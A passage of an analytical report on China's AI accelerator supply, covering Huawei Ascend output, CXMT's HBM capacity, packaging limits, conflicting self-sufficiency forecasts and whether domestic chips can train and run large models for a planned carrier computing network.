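The quantities support Epoch AI's reading. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes of memory, over four times as much as the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM need. If all the memory for the 950PRs were conventional HBM from CXMT, the company would have had to produce it in volume since early 2026, which is very hard to reconcile with the reports of small quantities and poor yields in the autumn.

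Huawei could use the same approach again. CXMT makes far more LPDDR than HBM, and SMIC appears to have spare logic dies. The 960PR may also use slower memory if it follows its predecessor, though Epoch AI sees no sign of this in the specifications Huawei has published. But the supply of LPDDR is limited too. Wang and colleagues expect worldwide DRAM production to fall short of demand by more than 10% in 2027, so Huawei would be competing with phone and computer makers. A network full of 950PRs would also be poorly suited to some of the work the carriers want to sell.

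### How fast Chinese HBM could grow

Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend mainly on how many wafers CXMT uses to make HBM. The table shows SemiAnalysis's estimates, as published by Wang and colleagues, and the share of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get. The last column is a rough calculation of the average number of wafers used for each year's accelerators, assuming that CXMT adds capacity steadily and that each wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator.

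| Year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year-end | Huawei's share | Average wafers per month behind that year's accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% | 8,000–9,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% | 32,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% | 60,000 |

The difference between the second and last columns matters because the 30,000 wafers per month for 2026 is a year-end rate, not CXMT's rate for the whole year. Epoch AI says that its two timing assumptions, the year-end reading and the five-month delay, cut its estimate of accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four. Without them, the estimate would be nearly a million instead of 240,000.

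The same delay raises the estimate for 2027, because HBM wafers started in late 2026 will go into accelerators finished in 2027. If yields stay where they are, the average of 32,000 wafers would give Huawei enough HBM for 800,000 to 950,000 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, or only 530,000 to 630,000 of the full 144-gigabyte version. Another 750,000 of the 950PR would bring Huawei's total to between 1.3 million and 1.7 million accelerators without any foreign memory.

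That would be about as many accelerators as in 2026, and slightly more than the 1.2 million a year the national network might need. It would not meet the combined demand from the network and private buyers, which might be 1.9 million to 2.4 million.

But the calculation assumes that CXMT is on schedule. If it is six months late, as reports from the autumn suggest it might be, Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM in 2027 for only about 500,000 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs, and its total would be around 1.25 million. Newer accelerators with more memory per chip would also reduce the number Huawei could make, although each would do more work.

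Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, or about two 950DTs, so this would be about 2 million 950DTs. That is more than the network's estimated needs for the year and within the estimated range for the network and private buyers combined. It would be only about 1% of Nvidia's output, as Epoch AI stresses, but that comparison has little bearing on the Chinese plan.

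Epoch AI's assumptions also leave 35% of CXMT's HBM for other designers, such as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. If they got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, they could add almost half as much again. The figure also excludes any accelerators with LPDDR-like memory. Chinese memory makers could therefore supply enough for the plan's annual needs by 2028, but that would be too late to build much of the network before the government's date for linking it.

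Epoch AI also sketched an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese factories process 2 million DRAM wafers per month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI calls this much rougher than its other estimates, and some forecasts put China's total DRAM capacity at only 1.4 million wafers per month by then. If growth is close to that fast, though, most of the Chinese HBM available over the plan's five years will arrive in the last two.

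CXMT could beat these forecasts if the government told it to. Digital Today cites reports that the company planned to use 60,000 wafers per month for HBM3 in 2026, twice SemiAnalysis's figure. This looks more like an ambition than actual capacity, given how little HBM CXMT was making in the autumn. SemiAnalysis already allows for government pressure to put HBM ahead of more profitable products, and still forecasts that HBM will use only 20% of CXMT's wafers in 2028.

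CXMT won't run out of DRAM wafers. Counterpoint Research expects it to grow from 320,000 to 420,000 wafers per month by 2027, though it considers CXMT's HBM unproven at scale. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that CXMT's planned factory in Shanghai would be two to three times the size of its Hefei headquarters. Making good HBM stacks from those wafers is harder. CXMT needs specialised machines to make and fill the vertical holes in the stacks, and US export controls cover some of the American machines. Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT could still buy this equipment from Japan and had stockpiled years' worth of tools. Chinese toolmakers are developing replacements, but Tom's Hardware warns that yields could improve more slowly if memory makers depend on entirely new local equipment.

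Better yields would help at least as much as more wafers. If CXMT raised its overall yield from 25% to 50%, still well below SK Hynix's, the same wafers would give Huawei twice as much memory.

### Can Chinese companies package enough accelerators?

Chinese packaging companies stack DRAM dies into HBM for the accelerator industry and join the finished stacks to the logic dies. The largest are JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Wang and colleagues report that Tongfu has worked closely with CXMT for some time, while Patel and colleagues wrote that both JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to stack HBM.

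Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein saw advanced packaging as a limit on China's output in 2025, while Patel and colleagues blamed a shortage of HBM. The two explanations overlap because a packaging problem, such as being unable to stack enough DRAM dies, can cause an HBM shortage. JCET, for example, presented an HBM3E packaging design at a trade show in 2026 but cannot manufacture it, according to Wccftech.

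The second job, final assembly, is less likely to be holding Huawei back in 2026. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's suppliers had to assemble about 1 million packages in 2025 to get 800,000 accelerators, and will have to assemble 1.9 million in 2026 to get 1.5 million. If they do nearly double their output in a year, their capacity can grow quickly. The 950PR may also have made assembly easier, because its memory sits further from the logic dies and can probably do without some of the very fine wiring that HBM requires. The factory still has to join the two logic dies.

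Supplying both the network and private buyers with 2.4 million accelerators a year would take 3 million packages, about 60% more than in 2026. Chinese packagers can still buy most of the equipment they need. Epoch AI lists the machines for dicing, aligning and bonding dies as free of US export controls, and those for thinning wafers face only limited restrictions. Epoch AI also reports that China accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of advanced bonding machines, in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. Some of those machines will make other kinds of chips, so Besi's sales are only a loose guide to accelerator capacity.

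Packaging yield matters even when there are enough packaging lines, because a failed package can waste the memory inside it. At an 80% yield, Huawei loses one set of HBM for every four accelerators it completes. Raising the yield to 90% would let it make 12.5% more accelerators from the same memory.

Packaging yield may fall as Huawei puts more silicon into each package to reach its performance targets. The 950DT has two logic dies and four memory stacks. If an 80% yield reflects an equal risk of failure for each of those six parts, each part is attached successfully about 96% of the time. At that rate, a package with twelve parts would have a yield of 64%. Huawei may never build one with exactly twelve parts, and its suppliers will gain experience, but packaging could limit production more than memory does around 2028, when Chinese HBM becomes more plentiful.

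## Why do forecasts of China's self-sufficiency disagree?

Published figures for China's self-sufficiency in AI chips in 2025, a year that is already over, range from 8% to 58%, mostly because forecasters define the ratio differently. For 2028, they also disagree about how many chips Chinese companies can make. The national network would take about a quarter of that year's output of Chinese accelerators under the most optimistic forecast and about four-fifths under a more cautious one.

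### The forecasts side by side

Bernstein is the most optimistic. It expects domestic supply to grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $19 billion in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, slightly more than that year's demand of $88 billion. These figures come second-hand from a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* and from the website Aigazine. The two sources agree where they overlap, and the figures appear to date from late 2025. Bernstein was more cautious in its own July 2025 report, *中国AI芯片大报告* (2025), where it expected Chinese vendors to reach about 55% self-sufficiency by 2027.

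In March 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that China's self-sufficiency would reach 76% in 2030. It had raised the forecast to 86% by 26 April, when *China's AI Accelerators* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the higher figure. Morgan Stanley's *China AI* (2026) repeated that figure in May and gave 41% for 2025. In June, *Build for Future AI Infrastructure* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026) showed the calculation for 2030, in which Chinese factories could support $58 billion of accelerator revenue in a $67 billion market.

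Goldman Sachs, which counts wafers, expects the shortfall in chips made on 7nm and newer processes to shrink from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2035, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). TrendForce has the highest figure for this year. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), it says that domestic products are on track to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market.

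| Forecaster | Date | Unit | What the percentage measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | July 2025 | Dollars | Domestic vendors' share of the market | 55% in 2027 |
| Bernstein | Late 2025 | Dollars | Domestic supply divided by demand | 57% in 2027; 104% in 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | March 2026 | Dollars | Domestic supply divided by the market | 76% in 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | April to June 2026 | Dollars | Revenue Chinese factories could support, divided by the market | 86% in 2030 |
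| TrendForce | August 2026 | Unclear, perhaps chips | Domestic share of the high-end market | Nearly 90% in 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | Wafers | Domestic supply divided by demand, for all advanced chips | 8% in 2025; 66% in 2035 |

### Is the 76% figure right?

Tom's Hardware wrote in its June article on the plan that Chinese suppliers would cover about 76% of demand by 2030, in a market heading toward $67 billion. Other reports pair the 76% figure with a $51 billion market, so the article appears to have mixed two editions of Morgan Stanley's forecast.

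The $51 billion figure is almost certainly the part of a $67 billion market that Chinese companies would supply, since it is 76% of $67 billion. GMT8 Press' *Morgan Stanley*, a news summary from March 2026, already pairs 76% with $67 billion. The $51 billion appears in a report by the Vietnamese site Index.vn, which calls it the size of China's AI chip market but also gives a "GPU market" of $67 billion. The figures for 2024 fit this reading too. A market that reaches $67 billion after growing 23% a year would have been worth about $19 billion in 2024. Index.vn gives a domestic share of 33% for that year, or roughly $6 billion, which is the starting value it reports for the supposed $51 billion market.

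Tom's Hardware paired the numbers correctly but used a forecast that Morgan Stanley had replaced at least six weeks earlier. The bank left its forecast for the market at $67 billion and raised only the Chinese supply, from $51 billion to $58 billion, which increased China's share from 76% to 86%. Both percentages describe the whole country in 2030, so neither shows whether the carriers will meet the plan's 80% floor. The carriers could buy more than 80% of their accelerators from Chinese suppliers while private companies bought a far smaller share.

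Morgan Stanley's supply forecasts have also changed a lot. In 2025 it halved its estimate of Chinese AI chip revenue because of poor yields at SMIC, Zafar reported in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. By December it was raising its forecast for 2026 from 94 billion yuan to 113 billion, Longport reported. In April, Chan and colleagues at the bank forecast that Cambricon's 2026 revenue would reach 20.9 billion yuan, but that already looks too high because the company is on course for about 13 billion. Morgan Stanley also has a financial interest, since it recommends shares in Cambricon and SMIC and owned at least 1% of Cambricon at the end of April.

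### How the domestic share can rise without more chips

Bernstein's figures for 2025 give two different estimates of China's self-sufficiency. Domestic supply of $16 billion is 43% of the $37 billion in demand, but the forum post also says that the same $16 billion gave Chinese companies a 58% share. Both can be true if buyers spent only about $28 billion because they could not get the other $9 billion worth of chips they wanted.

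Bernstein's July 2025 report suggests that sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules, explain the gap between the 43% and 58% domestic shares. Bernstein expected total sales of $37 billion that year, including $10.5 billion from renewed H20 sales. Without the H20 sales, the total would have been $26.5 billion, close to the $28 billion implied by the 58% share. The domestic share would have risen from 43% to about 60% with no increase in Chinese chip production.

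The same effect probably explains much of TrendForce's 90%. TrendForce says that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 to China remain highly uncertain, and if few foreign chips arrive, Chinese ones will dominate sales. TrendForce also reported this year that the gap between computing demand and supply keeps widening. Bernstein's forecast suggests how large the gap could be. If its $19 billion of domestic supply made up 90% of sales in 2026, buyers would spend about $21 billion. Demand would be around $50 billion if it is roughly midway between Bernstein's figures for 2025 and 2027. Chinese companies would then have 90% of the market but meet less than 40% of demand.

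China can also have enough chips when the ratio is low, if imports cover the rest. In July 2025 Bernstein thought the Chinese market might have enough chips by 2027, with domestic vendors supplying 55% and imports the remainder. It later forecast nearly the same ratio for 2027, 57%, but expected the shortage to last through that year. The most likely reason is that Bernstein had become less confident about imports.

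### Dollars, chips and wafers

The domestic share can be much higher by number of chips than by spending, because Nvidia's chips cost more. Chan and colleagues put the price of an H200 in China at $30,000 and that of Huawei's Ascend 950PR at about $8,600. A buyer with 90 of the Huawei chips and ten H200s has a domestic share of 90% by number but only 72% by spending. If TrendForce is counting chips, its 90% could be well below Morgan Stanley's 86% when measured in dollars.

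Dollar figures also change with prices. In April, Chan and colleagues reported that some Chinese vendors were cutting prices to gain customers. By September, Huawei, Cambricon and others were raising theirs by 20% to 50% because memory had become more expensive. Increases of that size would lift Bernstein's $19 billion for 2026 to between $23 billion and $28 billion with no change in the number of chips. If buyers had fixed budgets, they would receive less computing power even as measured self-sufficiency rose.

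Goldman Sachs's wafer count avoids the price problem but covers far more than AI. Goldman expects Chinese factories to supply 410,000 advanced wafers per month by 2035, against demand for 619,000, according to *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*, the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of a South China Morning Post article. It expects supply to grow by 46% a year and demand by 17%. Working backwards at those rates, supply in 2025 would have been about 9,000 wafers per month and demand about 129,000.

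Goldman's supply figure of 9,000 wafers per month is far below the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Goldman is probably counting only the usable part of each wafer, because it assumes a 23% yield for 2026, and 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000.

The demand figure probably includes phone and computer processors as well as accelerators, and foreign factories make most of those for Chinese companies. Many of the dies in Huawei's 2025 accelerators also came from TSMC. Those dies count as domestic in a forecast based on sales but not in one based on Chinese wafers. Goldman's 8% for 2025 is therefore compatible with Morgan Stanley's 41%.

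Forecasts also differ in which chips they count. MetaX's new C600 uses a 12nm-class process at SMIC, according to Chan and colleagues, so a dollar forecast includes its sales, but Goldman's total excludes its wafers. Iluvatar CoreX, another Shanghai designer, has TSMC make its chips, so they add to self-sufficiency only if a forecaster counts by designer instead of counting what Chinese factories produce.

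### What counts as demand?

Morgan Stanley measures demand by what it expects companies to buy. Index.vn reports that the bank forecasts $130 billion of Chinese cloud investment in 2030 and expects about 51% of it to go to AI chips and related infrastructure, which is roughly the $67 billion market. (That 51% also supports the earlier assumption that accelerators would take half of the network's budget.) Measuring demand by spending can hide a shortage, because Tencent's missed spending target in 2025 would have been recorded as lower demand.

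Bernstein tries to count purchases that buyers wanted to make but could not. In July 2025, it started from its sales forecast from before Washington restricted the H20, and treated the gap between that forecast and the available supply as a shortage. The result is closer to what buyers wanted, though still limited by what they had planned to spend.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, views demand more broadly. It argues that China's need for computing power is growing exponentially as AI models advance, so the shortage will worsen. On that view, Chinese factories could fill every order in 2028 and the country would still have too little computing power to keep up with American laboratories. The argument may well be right, but the carriers' network has a fixed budget, so it has little bearing on whether they can fill that network.

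These choices greatly affect the results. Bernstein forecasts demand of $88 billion in 2028, almost a third more than Morgan Stanley forecasts for the entire market in 2030. If Chinese suppliers delivered the $58 billion that Morgan Stanley expects in 2030 and demand were $88 billion, self-sufficiency would be 66% instead of 86%.

Spending in 2026 suggests that Morgan Stanley underestimates the market. Bernstein expects Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to invest $111 billion this year in data centers and other AI projects, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That would be 85% of what Morgan Stanley expects the whole cloud sector to invest in 2030. The comparison is rough because Huawei's investments probably include chip development and factories, but the total also excludes the other companies in the market.

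The plan could also raise demand for accelerators. Bernstein's forecast and all of Morgan Stanley's predate the first report of the plan, on 9 June. If half of the plan's budget went to accelerators, Chinese and foreign, that would be $29.5 billion a year. Adding this to Morgan Stanley's forecast of the 2030 market would bring the total to $96.5 billion and lower self-sufficiency from 86% to 60%. This is an extreme case, since the bank's forecast may already include some of the carriers' spending, and private companies might buy fewer accelerators if they could rent capacity on the network. Still, Tom's Hardware judged the plan's feasibility using a forecast made before the plan was known.

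### Self-sufficiency in 2028, calculated in two ways

Even when forecasters agree on the unit and the level of demand, they can get very different results if they expect different components to limit production. The calculation below uses Bernstein's estimate of $88 billion in demand in 2028 and a price of $10,000 per accelerator, which Chan and colleagues give for the Ascend 910C. At that price, demand would be 8.8 million accelerators.

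Suppose that logic dies are the limit:

1. Morgan Stanley expects 42,000 suitable wafers per month in 2028.
2. At a 35% yield, those wafers contain enough working dies for 12.6 million Ascend 950s a year.
3. If a fifth of the packages fail, 10.1 million accelerators remain.
4. Self-sufficiency is 10.1 divided by 8.8, or 115%.

Now suppose that memory is the limit:

1. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM would let Huawei make the equivalent of about 2 million Ascend 950DTs in 2028.
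2. Other Chinese designers could make about 1 million more with the HBM that Huawei doesn't get.
3. If Huawei also made 750,000 accelerators with slower memory, as it plans to in 2026, the total would be 3.75 million.
4. Self-sufficiency is 3.75 divided by 8.8, or 43%.

Changing the price scales both ratios equally. At $20,000 per accelerator, demand would be only 4.4 million accelerators and the ratios would be 230% and 85%, so the first would still be 2.7 times the second.

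Bernstein's forecast is close to the estimate based on logic dies. At $10,000 each, its $91 billion of supply would be 9.1 million accelerators, more than twice the memory-based estimate. Zuhair reports in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* that Bernstein expects Chinese companies to overcome all their supply constraints, including Huawei's shortage of HBM. Bernstein's forecast also requires supply to grow by 133% between 2027 and 2028. Given CXMT's delays and low yields, the memory-based estimate is safer for 2028, though Huawei could exceed it by selling more accelerators with slower memory. In either case, the domestic share of sales would be close to 100% if foreign chips stay out of the market.

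### How much of China's output would the network take?

Under the earlier assumptions, and if spending is spread evenly over five years, the network would need about $23.6 billion of Chinese accelerators a year. Comparing this figure with dollar forecasts does not require assuming a price per accelerator.

Comparing the network's budget with production in chips requires an average price per chip, and Chan and colleagues' prices suggest that the $20,000 assumed earlier is too high for most of what China makes today. At their prices, the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would sell for $10.7 billion. That is close to Huawei's projected revenue of $12 billion and leaves little room for the more expensive 950DT, which is consistent with its late start. An average price of $10,000 also reconciles the national totals, because the 1.85 million accelerators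 estimated earlier for Huawei and Cambricon would be worth $18.5 billion, almost exactly Bernstein's figure for 2026. At that price, the network's budget would buy 2.4 million accelerators a year.

The table shows the share of Chinese supply that the network would absorb on each forecast.

| Supply forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 124% of $19 billion | 61% of $39 billion | 26% of $91 billion |
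| Morgan Stanley (2027 and 2028 interpolated) | About 140% of $17 billion | 112% of $21 billion | 79% of $30 billion |
| Accelerator estimates, limited by memory | 128–152% of 1.55–1.85 million | 112–148% of 1.6–2.1 million | 63% of 3.75 million |
| Goldman Sachs (usable advanced wafers per month) | 25% of 14,000 | 17% of 20,000 | 12% of 29,000 |

The 2026 figure for Morgan Stanley is the 113 billion yuan forecast from December. The other two figures are based on the assumptions that the market grows by 23% a year to $67 billion and that self-sufficiency rises evenly from 41% in 2025 to 86% in 2030. The 2028 figure may be too low, because the bank expects wafer supply to double that year. If revenue rose in line with wafer supply, Chinese supply would be worth $49 billion and the network would take 48% of it.

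The third row combines the estimates for Huawei with those for other designers. For 2027, it adds 300,000 to 400,000 accelerators made with the HBM that CXMT sells to Huawei's competitors. If the carriers mostly bought 950DTs at $20,000, they would need half as many chips, and the percentages in this row would also halve. The carriers would then be competing for the one model that depends on scarce HBM.

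Goldman's row is based on steady growth, but the bank expects SMIC to add capacity quickly at first, so Chinese supply in these years could be higher than the row shows. The row confirms that the network would use a modest share of the country's logic dies, but it doesn't include memory. TrendForce's 90% can't be compared with the network's needs because it is a share with no volume given.

The results for 2026 are hypothetical because the government has not yet issued the computing plan, but 2027 could be a real test. Only Bernstein expects enough supply that year for the network to buy at an even pace and leave some for other buyers. Of the $39 billion in supply it forecasts, $15.4 billion would remain for private companies. If its demand forecast of $69 billion includes the network, those companies would want $39.5 billion of accelerators, and Chinese suppliers could meet 39% of that demand.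 That is less than the 46% of accelerator spending that executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence planned for domestic products. Under the other two accelerator forecasts, the carriers could buy every Chinese accelerator made in 2027 and still have money left.

If the carriers tried to install everything within three years, they would need $39.3 billion of Chinese accelerators a year. This demand would take all of the supply Bernstein forecasts for 2027 and 43% of it for 2028. It would exceed the interpolated Morgan Stanley figure in both years and slightly exceed the memory-limited estimate in 2028.

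Spending more of the money later would make the plan easier to carry out. On the interpolated Morgan Stanley figures, Chinese companies would supply about $168 billion of accelerators from 2026 to 2030, including $100 billion in the last two years. The network's $118 billion would be 70% of the total. Such a large share for one customer would be hard to sustain, though the state could give the carriers priority. Chan and colleagues note that telecom companies and other state-linked buyers already care more than private buyers about a secure domestic supply. If the carriers get priority, the network could meet the 80% floor even in a year of severe shortage, and private companies would have to import more or wait.

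## Can domestic chips do the work the network is meant for?

Chinese accelerators can train and run large AI models, but the work takes many more chips than it would with Nvidia's, and a lot of engineering to use them efficiently. In 2025 DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, gave up trying to train a model on Huawei's chips. By the end of 2026, several Chinese companies had trained large models on domestic chips. One of them was China Telecom, one of the two carriers that would run most of the network.

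### What 80% of the chips would deliver

Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as much arithmetic per second at 8-bit precision as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950DT's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data, is 4 terabytes per second, similar to the H100's. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic but has twice the bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar.

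Epoch AI's production estimates show how little a count of chips can reveal. The 1.5 million accelerators it expects Huawei to make in 2026 have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 each. Nvidia's 5.9 million have that of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 each. Suppose a data center has 100 accelerators, of which 80 are Chinese:

| What is compared | 80 Chinese chips | 20 Nvidia chips | Chinese share |
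|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| H100-equivalents, with the average Nvidia chip of 2026 | 47 | 78 | 38% |
| H100-equivalents, with Nvidia H200s | 47 | 20 | 70% |
| Memory bandwidth, with 950DTs and B300s | 320 TB/s | 160 TB/s | 67% |

The H200, which the US government has agreed to let Nvidia sell to China, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. If the foreign chips were average Nvidia products instead of H200s, 97 of every 100 accelerators would have to be Chinese to supply 80% of the computing power.

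The network's budget would buy an estimated 5.9 million Chinese accelerators over five years, as many chips as Nvidia will make in 2026 alone. If they were all 950DTs, they would have the computing power of about 3 million H100s, roughly an eighth of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 chips.

The average computing power of Huawei's accelerators may also fall before it rises. Epoch AI's total implies that the older 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, compared with 0.5 for the 950, which has much smaller logic dies. The 910C figure is for 16-bit arithmetic because that chip does not support the 8-bit format. Once Huawei runs out of parts for the 910C, its average accelerator will provide less computing power than in 2026 until the 960 is available in large numbers.

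Tom's Hardware reported in June that Chinese chip executives estimate the country is five to ten years behind in AI data center chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is three to four years behind and expects the lag to last until at least 2030. It expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be 17.5 times as fast, on paper, as Huawei's 950. The 960DT, which Huawei has since moved up to early 2027, would roughly halve that gap.

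### Training a model and running it

Companies use accelerators to pretrain, post-train and run AI models. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers refine it to follow instructions and carry out particular tasks. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes inference as relatively simple work at which Chinese chips had already succeeded, and says they struggled with training.

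Inference itself has two stages, which need different hardware. The chips first read the whole prompt (prefill) and then write the answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time (decode). China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview model illustrates the difference. It has 285 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for any one token. Suppose each parameter takes up one byte, and pretend that a single chip could hold the whole model:

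- To write one token for one user, a 950DT needs about 4 milliseconds to fetch 17 gigabytes of parameters and only 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The 950PR, whose memory is slower, needs about 11 milliseconds for the same fetch.
- To read a prompt of 10,000 tokens, either chip needs about 340 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Fetching the entire model once takes 71 milliseconds on the 950DT and 178 on the 950PR, so the slower memory barely matters.

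Operators narrow the gap in the writing stage by serving many users at once, because several users can then share one memory fetch. Even so, the 950PR suits reading prompts and the 950DT suits writing answers. The 950DT is also better for training, which needs fast memory and constant communication between chips.

H100-equivalents therefore understate how useful Chinese chips are for inference. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make enough accelerators in 2028 to match the arithmetic performance of about 1 million H100s and, by Epoch AI's estimate, the memory bandwidth of 2.8 million. McKinsey forecasts that inference will need more computing power than training worldwide by 2030, according to the South China Morning Post. If the network's customers follow that pattern, they will mostly use it for inference, which is what Chinese chips do best, but the carriers will still need to get enough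 950DTs.

### From DeepSeek's failed run to the models of 2026

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips, and could not complete a successful training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*.

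In June 2026, the Tom's Hardware article on the plan cited this episode as a sign that domestic chips still struggled with the heaviest training work. Less than three weeks later, the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it said it had pretrained entirely on domestic hardware. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that Meituan did not name the supplier but used Huawei's communication software. *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the training cluster had 50,000 Chinese-made processors.

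杨 (2026) reported in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that Meituan's engineers had to deal with hardware faults, communication errors and numerical instability, and cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. The cluster eventually processed more than a trillion tokens a day, enough to get through the model's 30 trillion tokens of training data in about a month.

That speed is practical, but probably well below the hardware's theoretical peak. Training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use, and LongCat-2.0 uses 48 billion parameters per token on average. At a trillion tokens a day, each of the 50,000 chips would do about 67 trillion useful calculations per second, less than a tenth of a 910C's peak. The true share would be higher if Meituan used weaker chips or trained on only part of the cluster.

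China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is the most relevant case for the network. The carrier trained it from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, Huawei's software for building models, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). In the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese model evaluation, Xing4.1-Preview tied for third in agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leader, and came third in coding. China Telecom's technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), says the company is now training trillion-parameter models on Ascend.

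Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, for the state-run Global Times, that ByteDance has also finished pretraining its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. The examples outside Huawei's ecosystem are smaller. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image model trained on 224 Hygon accelerators. The training required "substantial software engineering" with help from the hardware supplier.

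How DeepSeek used domestic chips is less clear. Shen wrote that its V4-Pro model, released in April 2026, relied on them only for inference. But Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, cites a Reuters report that Ascend chips did some of the training. Both could be right if DeepSeek pretrained the model on American chips and used Ascend for a later stage. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The 2026 cases show that training on Chinese chips is possible, but Meituan and China Telecom had far more engineers to work on the problem than most of the network's customers will.

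### Thousands of weaker chips in one system

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Huawei's CloudMatrix system beat Nvidia's comparable server on total computing power, memory and bandwidth by linking 384 chips, but used "significantly more power". Huawei's new Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, can do as much arithmetic at 4-bit precision as about 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks. It fills 128 racks of 64 chips each, not counting any that hold only network switches.

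Large systems are especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, such as LongCat-2.0 and Xing4.1-Preview. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. With more chips, each chip stores and runs fewer experts, so its limited speed matters less.

The chips also have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia's rack lets all 72 chips send data to one another at full speed at the same time, 900 gigabytes per second each. Huawei can do this for 384 chips, at 400 gigabytes per second each, but not for the 8,192 chips in its Atlas 950. In that system, the 64 chips in a rack have the fastest connections to one another. Sixteen racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight of these groups. Based on Huawei's figures, each chip can put 1 terabyte per second onto the network, but the data may arrive more slowly if it has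 to cross a congested link to a distant rack. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the whole system performs.

A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the older 384-chip system, which uses Ascend 910Cs. The team's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), reports that communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time in an initial profile. Traffic between experts accounted for only 7.6% of the total, which the team credits to the system's fast links. Most of the other communication time went to combining partial results and passing data between chips that held different layers of the model.

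Small delays also slow training more as a cluster grows. China Telecom's engineers reserved some of the ordinary processors in each server for training so that background tasks would not interrupt it. This raised training speed by 1% to 2% on 512 accelerators and by 5% to 10% on 8,192. The larger cluster gained more because one late chip can hold up all the others waiting for its data.

A cluster with more chips also breaks down more often. If each accelerator failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. A cluster of B300s with the same computing power would need only about 7,400 chips and would have one about every six hours. Engineers save copies of the model during training so that they can resume after a failure, but frequent restarts waste time. The larger cluster also needs more switches and optical links, which can break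 too.

### Huawei's software and Nvidia's

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that AI developers have relied on for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature and can leave much of a chip's capacity unused. The *SLAI T-Rex* team started from published open-source settings and got only 11.67% of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed. After reorganising the work and rewriting the slowest routines, it got 34.22%, which raised output as much as nearly tripling the number of chips would have.

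Much of the problem comes from operations that Ascend chips are poorly suited to. Matrix multiplication kept the part of the chip that performs it more than 90% busy. But DeepSeek's sparse attention, which picks out the earlier text that matters, took about a quarter of the computing time, and the units that do its arithmetic were mostly idle while they waited for data. China Telecom avoided some of these weaknesses by designing its model around the chip. It chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster.

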